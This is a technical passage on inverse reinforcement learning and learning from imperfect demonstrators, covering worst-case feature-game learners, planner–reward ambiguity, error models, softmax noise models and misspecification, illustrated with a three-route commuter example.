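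### Fast drivers and bad drivers

Syed and Schapire tested their algorithm in a driving simulator with a three-lane highway. The three features had higher values for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and driving faster. One demonstrator drove at top speed and didn't care about collisions. Another drove slowly, tried to hit cars and went off the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
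|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's learner | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's learner | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Their learner without a demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Feature matching reproduced both demonstrators exactly, while the new algorithm improved on both. The learner in the last row had no recordings and maximized its own worst-case return, $\min_w w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. It drove as safely and as fast as the learner that had watched the bad demonstrator. The improvement came from the designer, who had already told the learner that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad.

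Watching the driver take C every day does not change the learner's choice in the commuter example either. Without any recordings, it would still take A one day in eight and B otherwise, for a guaranteed score of 0.6375.

A better demonstrator can still change what the learner does. The learner drove fast after watching the fast driver, but at medium speed without a demonstrator. The recordings proved that a higher speed was possible, and the learner had to match it in case speed was all that mattered. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) studies a worst-case problem similar to the version without a demonstrator and also reduces it to planning under given weights.

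By the test, only the improvement over the bad demonstrator was guaranteed. The learner did better than that demonstrator on all three features, so it improved under every weighting. The fast demonstrator was already at top speed, which is optimal for a reward that counts only speed, so $v^*$ is zero for that driver. Halving the collisions is an improvement if collisions matter, which they surely do, but the theorem didn't guarantee it.

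### One linear program

In 2008, Syed and colleagues replaced the rounds of the algorithm with a single linear program. Instead of listing policies, the program searches over occupancy measures $d$ in the polytope $\Phi$ and maximizes a number $B$ subject to

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\phi_i(s,a)\,d(s,a) \;-\; \mu_i(\pi_E) \;\ge\; B \quad\text{for every feature } i.$$

The largest possible $B$ is $v^*$. Finding it on the 128 by 128 grid takes about 65,000 variables instead of $4^{16384}$ columns. The result is also a single policy rather than a mix of policies, which makes the learner's behaviour easier to describe. This is because every occupancy measure corresponds to a policy that chooses its actions afresh in each state.

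On the large grid with 64 regions, the linear program took 80 seconds to reach 95 per cent of an optimal demonstrator's return, while the fastest version of the older algorithm took 308. On a 48 by 48 grid with 2,304 regions, the linear program took 11 seconds, while the older algorithm took at least 1,128.

Speed turned out not to be everything. Syed and colleagues built three driving demonstrators, each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two. They scored the learners under 10,000 randomly chosen weightings of the features:

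| Demonstrator's strength | Demonstrator's return | Older algorithm | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 9.83 | 8.84 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 8.76 | 7.26 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 9.74 | 8.12 |

Each demonstrator is optimal under some reward in the class, so $v^*$ is zero in all three cases. When Syed and colleagues scored the learners by the one feature the demonstrator was best at, both methods only matched the demonstrator. Under random weights, both beat the demonstrator on average, the older algorithm by more. Syed and colleagues say the linear program fails to break ties well when several policies are better than the demonstrator's. When $v^*$ is zero, every policy that does no worse on any feature is a solution, including the demonstrator's own. Syed and colleagues suspect that a stronger guarantee holds for the older algorithm, but they don't prove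 one.

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) replaces the opponent that can choose any reward in the class with a probability distribution over rewards. One version maximizes the learner's margin over the demonstrator across that distribution, giving extra weight to the worst cases. In one test, it beat the linear program on both expected return and robustness. However, its margin is only as trustworthy as the distribution, while $v^*$ holds for every reward in the class.

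Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use an adversary, but for a different purpose. They consider the set of rewards under which the best policy beats the demonstrator by no more than a chosen amount. The adversary looks for the reward in this set under which the learner falls furthest short of the best policy, and the learner tries to keep that shortfall small. If the demonstrator is optimal under some reward in their reward class, the set includes that reward, so improvement over the demonstrator cannot be guaranteed.

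Their method does limit the possible loss. Copying the demonstrator never falls short by more than the allowance, so the learner's worst shortfall can't exceed the allowance either. Under the rewards in the set, the learner is therefore at most that far below the demonstrator. Zhou and Li aim for a policy that is acceptable for the task, which is reasonable when the reward is uncertain. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, adding their adversary to another imitation method raised that method's score from 81 to 93. This result compares two learners and doesn't show whether either beat the demonstrator.

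### When the class or the environment is wrong

All these guarantees assume that the true reward is in the class. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) notes that otherwise the learner may do worse than the demonstrator. If the commuter hates speed and cares about nothing else, C is the best route. A learner that assumes speed is good then makes things worse by 0.1375 a day.

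Small errors matter less. They loosen Syed and Schapire's bound and Abbeel and Ng's bound by the same amount, so the commuter's guarantee still holds with errors of up to about 0.07 a day.

The learner also has to know what each policy would lead to. Syed and Schapire sketch an extension for when it doesn't know this. The learner estimates the environment from the recordings and assumes that any action the demonstrator rarely took leads to a dead end. With enough recordings, this adds only a small error to the bound, but $v^*$ then refers to the learner's pessimistic estimate of the environment. A learner that had only seen the commuter take C would treat A and B as dead ends and couldn't recommend either.

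Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, restate the game for environments where the recordings may omit something that influenced the demonstrator. They subtract the learner's return from the demonstrator's, so a negative number means the learner did better. In their first example, a driver takes the better of two actions 90 per cent of the time and receives a reward of $\alpha$ each time. The learner is told only that $\alpha$ is positive. It always takes the better action and earns $\alpha$, while the driver averages $0.9\alpha$.

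The learner beats the demonstrator for every positive $\alpha$, but $v^*$ is still zero because the opponent can choose $\alpha$ arbitrarily close to zero. The class of all positive values isn't compact, because it excludes its boundary at zero. Requiring $\alpha$ to be at least 1 would guarantee a gain of 0.1. Unbounded rewards also cause problems. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which a worst-case objective over an unbounded set of feasible rewards diverges for every policy, so it can't help the learner choose between policies.

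In the second example, the driver responds to the brake lights of the car in front, which the recordings don't show. The right action depends on the lights, and the driver always chooses it. Both actions are therefore always followed by success in the recordings, so the learner calculates that every policy earns $\alpha$, the same as the driver. But a learner that can't see the lights earns only $0.5\alpha$ whatever it does, even though it is right about the sign of the reward.

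To prevent this, Bareinboim and colleagues test a diagram of causes and effects to find which observations a policy can safely use. The learner can then calculate the policy's results from the recordings, and the multiplicative-weights algorithm works as before. They also ran a simulation with a nonlinear reward, using a causal version of GAIL. They built in the information that the reward rises with two of its five components, and the learner outperformed the demonstrator. A causal method that only copied actions equalled the demonstrator, and the standard methods, which ignored the hidden causes, did worse.

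## Demonstrators who make mistakes

Syed and Schapire's learner could outdo the commuter because its designer already knew that speed and safety are good. A learner without that knowledge must infer the reward from the commuter's behaviour alone. If it also assumes that the commuter is optimal, it rules out the true reward before it starts planning.

### How a mistake excludes the true reward

The feasible reward set contains exactly the rewards under which the demonstrator's suboptimality gap is zero. So for the true reward $r^*$,

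$$\text{gap}_{r^*}(\pi_E) > 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; r^* \notin \mathcal{R}(\pi_E).$$

A learner that assumes the driver is optimal will rule out the true reward after any mistake, whether the driver loses 0.15 points a day or a thousandth of a point. If a Bayesian learner gives suboptimal actions a probability of zero, the first mistake in the demonstrations reduces the probability of the true reward to zero, however high its prior probability was.

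The rewards that remain may be close to the truth or far from it. The driver who always takes route A loses 0.10 a day under the true weights of (0.5, 0.5), but A is optimal under (0.63, 0.37), which only exaggerates the importance of speed. For the commuter who takes C, none of the remaining rewards is that close. Every nonzero weighting that makes C optimal has weights that add up to less than zero, so a route that gained equally in speed and safety would be worse under all of them.

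The learner's next step depends on which reward it picks. A reward that makes C the only best route leads it to copy the mistake. With a tie or a degenerate reward, the planner's tie-breaking rule determines the route. If the weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, no reward fits, and the learner has to relax its constraints.

Armstrong and Mindermann trace this last remedy to Ratliff and colleagues, who in 2006 added slack variables, which let other policies beat the demonstrator. The learner then looks for the reward under which the demonstrator falls short by the least. For the commuter, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, that reward is (0.625, 0.375), under which A and B both beat C by 0.1375. Syed and Schapire's game guarantees the same improvement.

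This learner does find an improvement, because it uses a reward outside the feasible set. But that reward doesn't determine whether it chooses A or B, and if only safety mattered, A would be worse than C by 0.3 a day. The improvement also depends on restricting the weights to be non-negative. Without that restriction, some weights make C optimal, so the learner would not need the slack.

### One habit, many explanations

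To keep the true reward among the candidates, the learner needs some account of how the driver got from wanting speed and safety to taking C. Armstrong and Mindermann call such an account a *planner*, a function $p$ that takes a reward and returns a policy. It contains all of a person's rationality and biases. A planner $p$ and a reward $R$ together explain a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The learner sees only $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$.

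Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward can explain every policy. The proof is to pick a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Here are four explanations of the commuter's habit:

| Planner | Weights (speed, safety) | Best route under those weights |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best route | (−3, 1) | C |
| Picks the worst route | (3, −1) | A |
| Takes C whatever the reward | (0.5, 0.5) | B |
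| Takes C whatever the reward | (0, 0) | Any |

All four predict that the driver will take C every day, so no recording of the commute can favour one over another, yet they lead to completely different advice. In Bayesian terms, two explanations that predict the same behaviour have the same likelihood, so

$$\frac{P(p,R \mid \text{data})}{P(p',R' \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(p,R)}{P(p',R')}.$$

The learner ends up with the same relative confidence in them as it had at the start.

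Watching the driver in other cities wouldn't distinguish the first two rows. For any planner $p$, define its opposite $-p$ by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R)$ in every environment, so someone who always does their best under one reward behaves exactly like someone who always does their worst under the negated reward. Observing a wide enough range of environments removes the harmful ambiguity about the reward when the learner knows that the demonstrator is optimal, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, but not when the planner is unknown.

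The simplest explanation of a demonstrator's policy need not be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. With very little extra code, that program can run the planner on the reward to produce the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. But a short program can also turn the policy into a useless explanation, such as a planner that always returns that policy, paired with a reward of zero, or a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward for copying the demonstrator. These are about as simple as an explanation can be. Negating both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a sensible reward from its opposite.

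The explanation a sensible person would give is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this effect as a bias has to include its size in each case. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, and they have to assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest code.

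They then ask how much a learner could lose by acting under this much ignorance. The *regret* of a policy is its suboptimality gap under the reward in question. By a theorem they take from Everitt and colleagues, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\max_{R}\,\text{gap}_R(\pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',R}\,\text{gap}_R(\pi').$$

Suppose each of the three routes could have any daily reward between −1 and 1. The largest possible loss, compared with taking the best route, is then 2 a day. The best precaution is to pick a route at random, which could still lose 1.33 a day on average. Copying the driver guarantees doing as well as the driver, but it could lose the full 2, because the driver may be taking the worst route.

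People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody could have learned them from behaviour alone. Anyone who looks at the table of routes and recommends B is relying on a normative assumption.

### The error model

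Christiano made a related argument in *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* (2015). Suppose a learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It must find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem and considers it wide open.

Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a human leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the person, the learner needs an *error model*, which separates behaviour it should keep from behaviour it should drop. More accurate prediction doesn't supply one, because a model that predicts people well has to predict their mistakes too.

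In an example from *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017), someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a small flaw in another part of the model could bring its accuracy below 99 per cent. A learner that selects models by accuracy would then infer the wrong motive.

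They also give an example of what a good error model can do. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The effort lowers her utility by 1, and the reward for finishing is an unknown $R$, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. If she were rational, she would do the task on the first day or never, but she waits until the last day.

One learner modeled Alice as optimal apart from random slips. After six days of her relaxing, it assigned a very high probability to $R$ being below 1, meaning that the paper wasn't worth the effort to her. A second learner allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give too much weight to whatever is immediate. Someone with this tendency may prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30, but choose 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow. The second learner never assigned a high probability to the paper not being worth the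 effort to Alice. An assistant that used its conclusions could improve on what Alice did alone by getting her to start on the first day, whereas one that relied on the first learner might have cancelled the paper on day six.

The same error model can do harm when the demonstrator's mistake has a different cause. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated how long the work would take, but a learner that attributes the behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

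A mistake that the learner understands can reveal more than correct behaviour would. *Human irrationality* (2021) illustrates this with a hole near two rewards. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one is larger. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward. A learner that knows the person is optimistic can therefore tell which reward is larger, and can still avoid the hole when it acts.

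Christiano accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally. Driving from one place to another is such a domain, but designing a city or running a company probably isn't. Skalse likewise thinks that researchers will never eliminate errors in models of behaviour, except possibly in very narrow domains. This exception is substantial, since many of the tasks that people want to teach by demonstration are narrow. Even in a narrow domain, though, somebody has to supply the error model. Choosing a route to work is about as narrow as a task can be, yet nobody can decide between the four explanations in the table without assuming something about the driver.

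Economists face the same problem. Under the doctrine of revealed preference, they infer what people want from what they choose by assuming that people choose what is best for them, so they can never find that someone chose badly. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, criticized this approach for using one preference ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), show how an extra assumption can solve the problem. After a coin has come up heads three times, a woman prefers a bet that pays 85 dollars on heads and 120 on tails to one that pays 120 on heads and 90 on tails. If we assume that she values money equally however the coin lands, she must think that tails has become more likely, which is the gambler's fallacy. After another three heads, she prefers four apples on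 heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She accepts less fruit to get oranges on the side she expects, so she must like oranges more. An adviser who knows that the coin is fair can choose better than she does, because both bets give her oranges half the time and the second gives her more fruit. However, her bets could not rule out the alternative assumption that she simply enjoys betting on tails after three heads. Researchers can also ask people directly. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, had people say which rules of rational choice they wanted to follow, and many then revised choices that broke those rules.

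### Learning the mistakes from data

Nobody can list all human biases in advance, so one approach is to learn the planner from data along with the reward. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated demonstrators in small mazes, where seven squares carried positive or negative rewards. Some demonstrators discounted hyperbolically, some saw only a few steps ahead, some were overconfident or underconfident about where a move would take them, and one was optimal. Each type also had a version that chose its actions with some randomness, making twelve in all.

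To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar mazes, and they used a neural network as the planner. This assumption wasn't enough, because the opposite planner with the negated rewards still fits the behaviour in every maze. They therefore tried two further assumptions. In one version, the learner was given the true rewards in 7,000 mazes, learned the planner from those, and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other, it was given no rewards, but they assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, and then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

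The table compares these versions with learners that used a fixed model of the demonstrator. The first column of results gives the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over all demonstrators. The second shows how often the learner predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions after the walls moved.

| Learner | Reward earned (%) | Actions predicted (%) |
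|---|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal demonstrator | 67.0 | 61.3 |
| Assumes random errors, with better actions more likely | 79.7 | 59.8 |
| Learns the planner from mazes with known rewards | 89.5 | 62.0 |
| Learns the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4 | 63.6 |
| Learns the planner from scratch | 2.6 | 72.4 |

The last row supports Christiano's argument. The learner that assumed nothing about the demonstrator's competence predicted actions best but received almost no reward. It found a planner and a reward function that together explained the behaviour, but the reward function was useless on its own.

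Learning the planner did better on average than assuming a fixed one, but the neural network was a poor planner. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact planning method that did not account for bias. With each of the five biased demonstrators that didn't act randomly, it earned more than either learned planner, between 87.5 and 98.9 per cent of the maximum reward. With a demonstrator that was optimal apart from random errors, it earned only 8.7 per cent.

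The exact method probably coped with bias because of the kind of task. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works as long as the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, since the learner can then identify that square and plan its own way there. The rewards depended only on location, so the learner couldn't attribute a detour to a reward for taking detours. In a task like this, a restricted reward class can partly replace an error model. But the percentages compare the learner with the best possible policy, so they don't show how often it beat the demonstrator.

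### When the error model is slightly wrong

Any model of people's mistakes will be wrong in some respects, so it matters how large an error in the inferred reward a small error in the model can cause. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) treats a model of behaviour as a function from rewards to policies. The learner assumes a function $f$, but the demonstrator follows $g$. If the true reward is $R^*$, the learner sees $g(R^*)$ and returns some reward $R$ with $f(R) = g(R^*)$. The model $f$ is *robust* to $g$ if this $R$ always has the same optimal policies as $R^*$.

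They prove that the assumption of optimality is not robust to any error. Let $f(R)$ list all the optimal actions in each state under a reward $R$. The learner assumes that the demonstrator follows $f$, but suppose the demonstrator follows $g$, which differs from $f$ for the true reward $R^*$. The learner infers a reward $R$ for which $f(R) = g(R^*)$. Since $g(R^*) \ne f(R^*)$, the learner rejects $R^*$, and any reward it infers instead also has the wrong set of optimal actions.

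A model that assumes only that better actions are more likely tolerates a much wider range of mistakes. It identifies the right optimal policies if and only if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A driver who took the best route, B, on 60 per cent of days and split the rest between A and C in any proportion would meet this condition. The commuter does not meet it, because the commuter's usual route is the worst of the three.

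The 2022 paper addressed only whether the inferred reward gives exactly the right optimal policies, and suggested that small errors in the discount factor or the environment would presumably lead to similar policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that this is not guaranteed. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders.

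Their first result concerns small errors in the observed policy. If a model is continuous (small changes in the reward lead to small changes in behaviour), then nearly identical policies can come from rewards at almost any distance from each other. This happens because nearly degenerate rewards have little effect on behaviour in such a model. For example, under weights of (0.001, 0.001), a driver who only slightly favours better routes takes each route about a third of the time. The same is true under (−0.001, −0.001), which ranks the routes in the opposite order. Requiring rewards to have a certain size doesn't solve the problem, because shaping can increase a reward's size without affecting behaviour.

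Errors in the discount factor can be just as damaging. The shaped reward for town and coast described earlier pays 1 for each day spent staying in town, 10 for moving to the coast and nothing for staying there. With a discount factor of 0.9, every policy that starts in town returns 10. Staying in town for good returns 11.1 with a discount factor of 0.91 and 9.1 with 0.89, while moving to the coast for good still returns 10. A learner that assumes 0.9 can therefore add any multiple of this reward to its answer without changing its predictions. If the person plans with 0.91, a large enough multiple outweighs what she really wants. Skalse and Abate prove that however small the error in the discount factor, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed, and they prove the same for errors in the transition probabilities.

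These are worst cases over all possible rewards, so they show that a bad inference is possible but not how often one would occur. Skalse and Abate point out that a smaller reward class might exclude the pairs of rewards that cause the problem. In the commuter's case, the discount factor does no harm because every route leads to the same situation the next morning. But a smaller class helps only if it contains the true reward, and the driver's behaviour can't establish that it does.

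## Demonstrators modelled as noisy

The most common error model treats mistakes as noise. It assumes that the demonstrator could take any action but takes better ones more often. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls the standard version the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. A learner that uses this model doesn't have to rule out the true reward when it sees a mistake, so it may find a policy that scores higher than the demonstrator's.

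### The softmax rule

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, plus the discounted value of what follows if the demonstrator goes on choosing in the same noisy way. The demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi_E(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q(s,a')/\tau\right)}.$$

This is the *softmax* or *Boltzmann* rule. The positive number $\tau$ is the *temperature*. An action worth $\tau$ more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Some researchers use the inverse temperature $1/\tau$ instead. Kim and colleagues, for example, give each demonstrator its own inverse temperature in a baseline method.

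In the example of the three routes, every route leads to the same situation the next morning, so only the daily values matter. A driver who followed the softmax rule with the true values would behave like this:

| Temperature | Route A | Route B | Route C | Average true value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 36% | 31% | 0.571 |
| 0.1 | 23% | 63% | 14% | 0.606 |
| 0.02 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0.1% | 0.649 |

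At very high temperatures the driver picks routes almost at random, and as the temperature falls towards zero the driver becomes almost certain to pick the best one.

There are two ways to derive the rule, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that they lead to the same model. In one, the demonstrator values randomness for its own sake. It maximizes

$$J_r(\pi) + \tau\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t H_\pi(s_t) \;\middle|\; \pi\right], \qquad H_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

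$H_\pi(s)$ is the *entropy* of the choice in state $s$. It is zero for a driver who always takes the same route and $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ for one who picks among three routes with equal probability. With a single state, the policy is the set of probabilities $q_a$ that maximizes $\sum_a q_a r_a - \tau\sum_a q_a \log q_a$. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivative with respect to each $q_a$ equals the same constant at the maximum, so $r_a - \tau\log q_a$ is the same for every route. Hence $q_a$ is proportional to $\exp(r_a/\tau)$.

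The other derivation comes from economics, where it underlies dynamic discrete choice. Each morning, every route's reward gets a random shock, such as a penalty for roadworks or a bonus because the driver wants to see the river. The driver knows these shocks, which are hidden from the learner, and picks the route with the highest total reward. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities are again softmax. Kang notes that no recording of states and actions can distinguish a driver who likes variety from one who responds to hidden shocks.

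### Room for improvement

A softmax demonstrator is optimal for return plus the entropy bonus. Because it takes every action with some probability, it is optimal for return alone only under a degenerate reward that makes all actions equally good. If a driver uses all three routes, a learner that assumes the driver is optimal for return must infer that the routes are equally good. A softmax learner can infer that they differ, because it allows for the driver sometimes choosing a worse route.

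The shortfall has a limit. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy with the highest return under the inferred reward $r$. The demonstrator's return plus bonus is at least as high as that of $\pi^*$, whose own bonus can't be negative. With $k$ actions, entropy is at most $\log k$ at each step, so

$$0 \;\le\; J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_E) \;\le\; \frac{\tau \log k}{1-\gamma}.$$

At a temperature of 0.1, a driver with three routes loses at most 0.11 a day. In the table above, the loss is 0.044.

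Whether the learner collects this gain depends on how it uses the fitted model. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the approach to model real driving data, which they describe as noisy and imperfect. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out their formula, in which the probability of a whole trajectory $\xi$ rises with its total reward:

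$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{\exp\left(w\cdot\phi(\xi)\right)}{\sum_{\xi'}\exp\left(w\cdot\phi(\xi')\right)},$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ is the sum of the features along the trajectory. The learner looks for the weights that make the recordings most probable. The slope of the log-likelihood is the demonstrator's average feature totals minus the model's, so at the best weights the two are equal. (Where actions have random results, this formula favours risky actions. Gleave and Toyer explain how a later version corrects this by counting only the entropy of the choices themselves.)

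The fitted stochastic policy therefore matches the demonstrator's features. If the true reward is linear in those features, the policy earns the same true return as the demonstrator, as any feature-matching policy would. Ziebart and colleagues promise "the same performance guarantees as existing methods", which for this policy means a return equal to the demonstrator's.

A learner can instead keep the inferred reward, drop the noise and choose the policy with the highest return. This *greedy* policy scores at least as high as the demonstrator on the inferred reward, and higher unless that reward is degenerate. But it no longer matches the demonstrator's features, so it is no longer guaranteed to equal the demonstrator's return under the true reward.

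### Two drivers

Suppose one driver takes B on 50 per cent of days, A on 30 per cent and C on 20 per cent. Another takes C on 50 per cent, B on 30 per cent and A on 20 per cent. The learner fits a separate reward for each route. With the temperature set to 1, it can match each driver's choices exactly by setting each route's reward to the logarithm of that route's share of days. For the driver who favours B, this gives −0.69 for B, −1.20 for A and −1.61 for C. The greedy learner then always takes the route with the highest reward.

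| Driver's habit | Greedy route | Inferred gain per day | Driver's true value | Learner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B 50%, A 30%, C 20% | B | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| C 50%, B 30%, A 20% | C | 0.34 | 0.555 | 0.50 |

The learner calculates the same gain for both drivers, because their shares differ only in the names of the routes. If it always takes the driver's most common route, it actually gains 0.06 a day with the driver who favours B and loses 0.055 with the driver who favours C. Copying only the most common choice removes rare mistakes, but if that choice is itself a mistake, the learner makes it every day. Modelling the demonstrator as noisy doesn't help the learner improve on the commuter who takes C every day. No finite rewards fit this habit exactly, because the other routes have a share of zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Closer fits only increase C's lead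 in estimated reward.

A smaller reward class can help. With one weight for speed and one for safety, the learner can still fit both drivers exactly. For the driver who favours B, the fitted weights are 3.24 and 2.96, which rescale to 0.52 and 0.48, close to the true equal weights. For the driver who favours C, they are −3.06 and −1.02, both with the wrong sign. If the learner also knows that neither weight can be negative, the best fit for that driver puts no weight on speed and about 0.8 on safety. The greedy route is then B, and the learner earns 0.65, whereas the noise model alone would have kept the driver's common mistake of choosing C.

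In tasks with several steps, the greedy policy isn't always the demonstrator's most common behaviour. For example, a driver makes a two-stage trip every day. On 60 per cent of days the driver takes the ring road and then one of ten exits, using each equally often. On the other 40 per cent the driver takes a direct road with no further choices. The logarithms of these shares are −0.51 for the ring road, −2.30 for any exit, −0.92 for the direct road and 0 for staying on it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a trip by ring road scores $-0.51 - 0.9 \times 2.30 = -2.58$ and a direct trip scores −0.92, so the greedy learner takes the direct road.

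In the model, the ring road is popular because of the entropy bonus from having ten exits, and the greedy learner ignores that bonus. If the driver doesn't care which exit to take, this explanation is wrong and the ring road may really be better.

### When the noise has a purpose

The inferred reward is the same whatever causes the demonstrator's choices to vary, but the cause determines whether the greedy learner's gain is real. Gleave and Toyer say that the entropy bonus lets a learner treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Taken literally, though, both derivations of softmax describe a demonstrator who makes no mistakes. For the driver who favours B, still with a temperature of 1, always taking B has an inferred value of −0.69 a day, compared with −1.03 for the driver's mixture. The difference of 0.34 is a real gain if the variation is error.

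If hidden shocks cause the variation, the driver takes A on days when A is the better choice. When the shocks average zero and are counted in the reward, the driver's value is $\log(0.5+0.3+0.2) = 0$ a day, while always taking B would give −0.69. The driver is then optimal in an environment whose state includes the shocks, so the original limit applies and no policy can do better. The same figures hold if the driver enjoys variety, because the entropy bonus exactly offsets the driver's −1.03.

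A study of storks gives a real example of this uncertainty. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) fitted softmax models to 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks, letting reward and temperature differ between journeys. The best model had four rewards and three temperatures. Among birds with the same inferred reward, those with higher temperatures moved less directly but tended to be further ahead on the route. Zhu and colleagues say this fits earlier findings that birds in front search for rising air and those behind follow their movements. A learner that treated the detours as noise might remove the search that helps the flock fly efficiently.

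### What softmax behaviour reveals

Unlike an optimal demonstrator's choices, softmax choices show how much better one action is than another, in units of temperature. They still do not determine the reward uniquely. Kang sets out a result from economics that, for a fixed temperature, two rewards produce the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by potential-based shaping. Multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same positive number also leaves the policy unchanged.

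To get a single answer, the learner needs a *normalization*, a convention that picks one reward from all those that fit equally well. Economists often set the reward of one action in each state to zero. van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, generalize this to fixing any chosen weighted average of the rewards in each state. Neither convention settles the scale. *TRAIL-IRL* does so by making the rewards average zero in each state and then giving them a fixed overall size, which determines both the reward and the temperature. For the driver who favours B, these conventions give:

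| Convention | Route A | Route B | Route C | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithms of the shares | −1.20 | −0.69 | −1.61 | 1 |
| Route C worth zero | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of zero | −0.04 | 0.48 | −0.44 | 1 |
| Average of zero and fixed size | −0.09 | 1.27 | −1.18 | 2.67 |

All four rank the routes in the same order, and under each, always taking B gains 0.34 times the temperature. The two van der Laan papers of 2025 prove more generally that, in the demonstrator's own environment and with the same discount factor, the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, with no normalization beyond the scale. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) applies this to the gain from acting at a different temperature and shows how to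 calculate confidence intervals for such quantities.

A learner can therefore estimate its improvement over the demonstrator without knowing the full reward, provided that the softmax model is true. The confidence intervals account for limited data but not for errors in that assumption. For the driver who favours C, more recordings would make the learner more certain that it gains 0.34 when it actually loses. The estimates are also unreliable when the demonstrator takes some action very rarely. In the first paper's error bound, the policy-estimation term grows with the inverse square of the smallest action probability, so it is 100 times as large when the rarest action is taken one day in a thousand as when it is taken one day in a hundred.

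### The theorem in *BiCQL-ML*

These results seem to contradict the theorem in *BiCQL-ML* that the demonstrator has the highest expected return of all policies under the learned reward. The paper assumes a softmax demonstrator, who takes every action with nonzero probability, and defines return as expected discounted reward with no entropy bonus. The driver who favours B is a counterexample, since the driver scores −1.03 a day under the fitted reward and always taking B scores −0.69.

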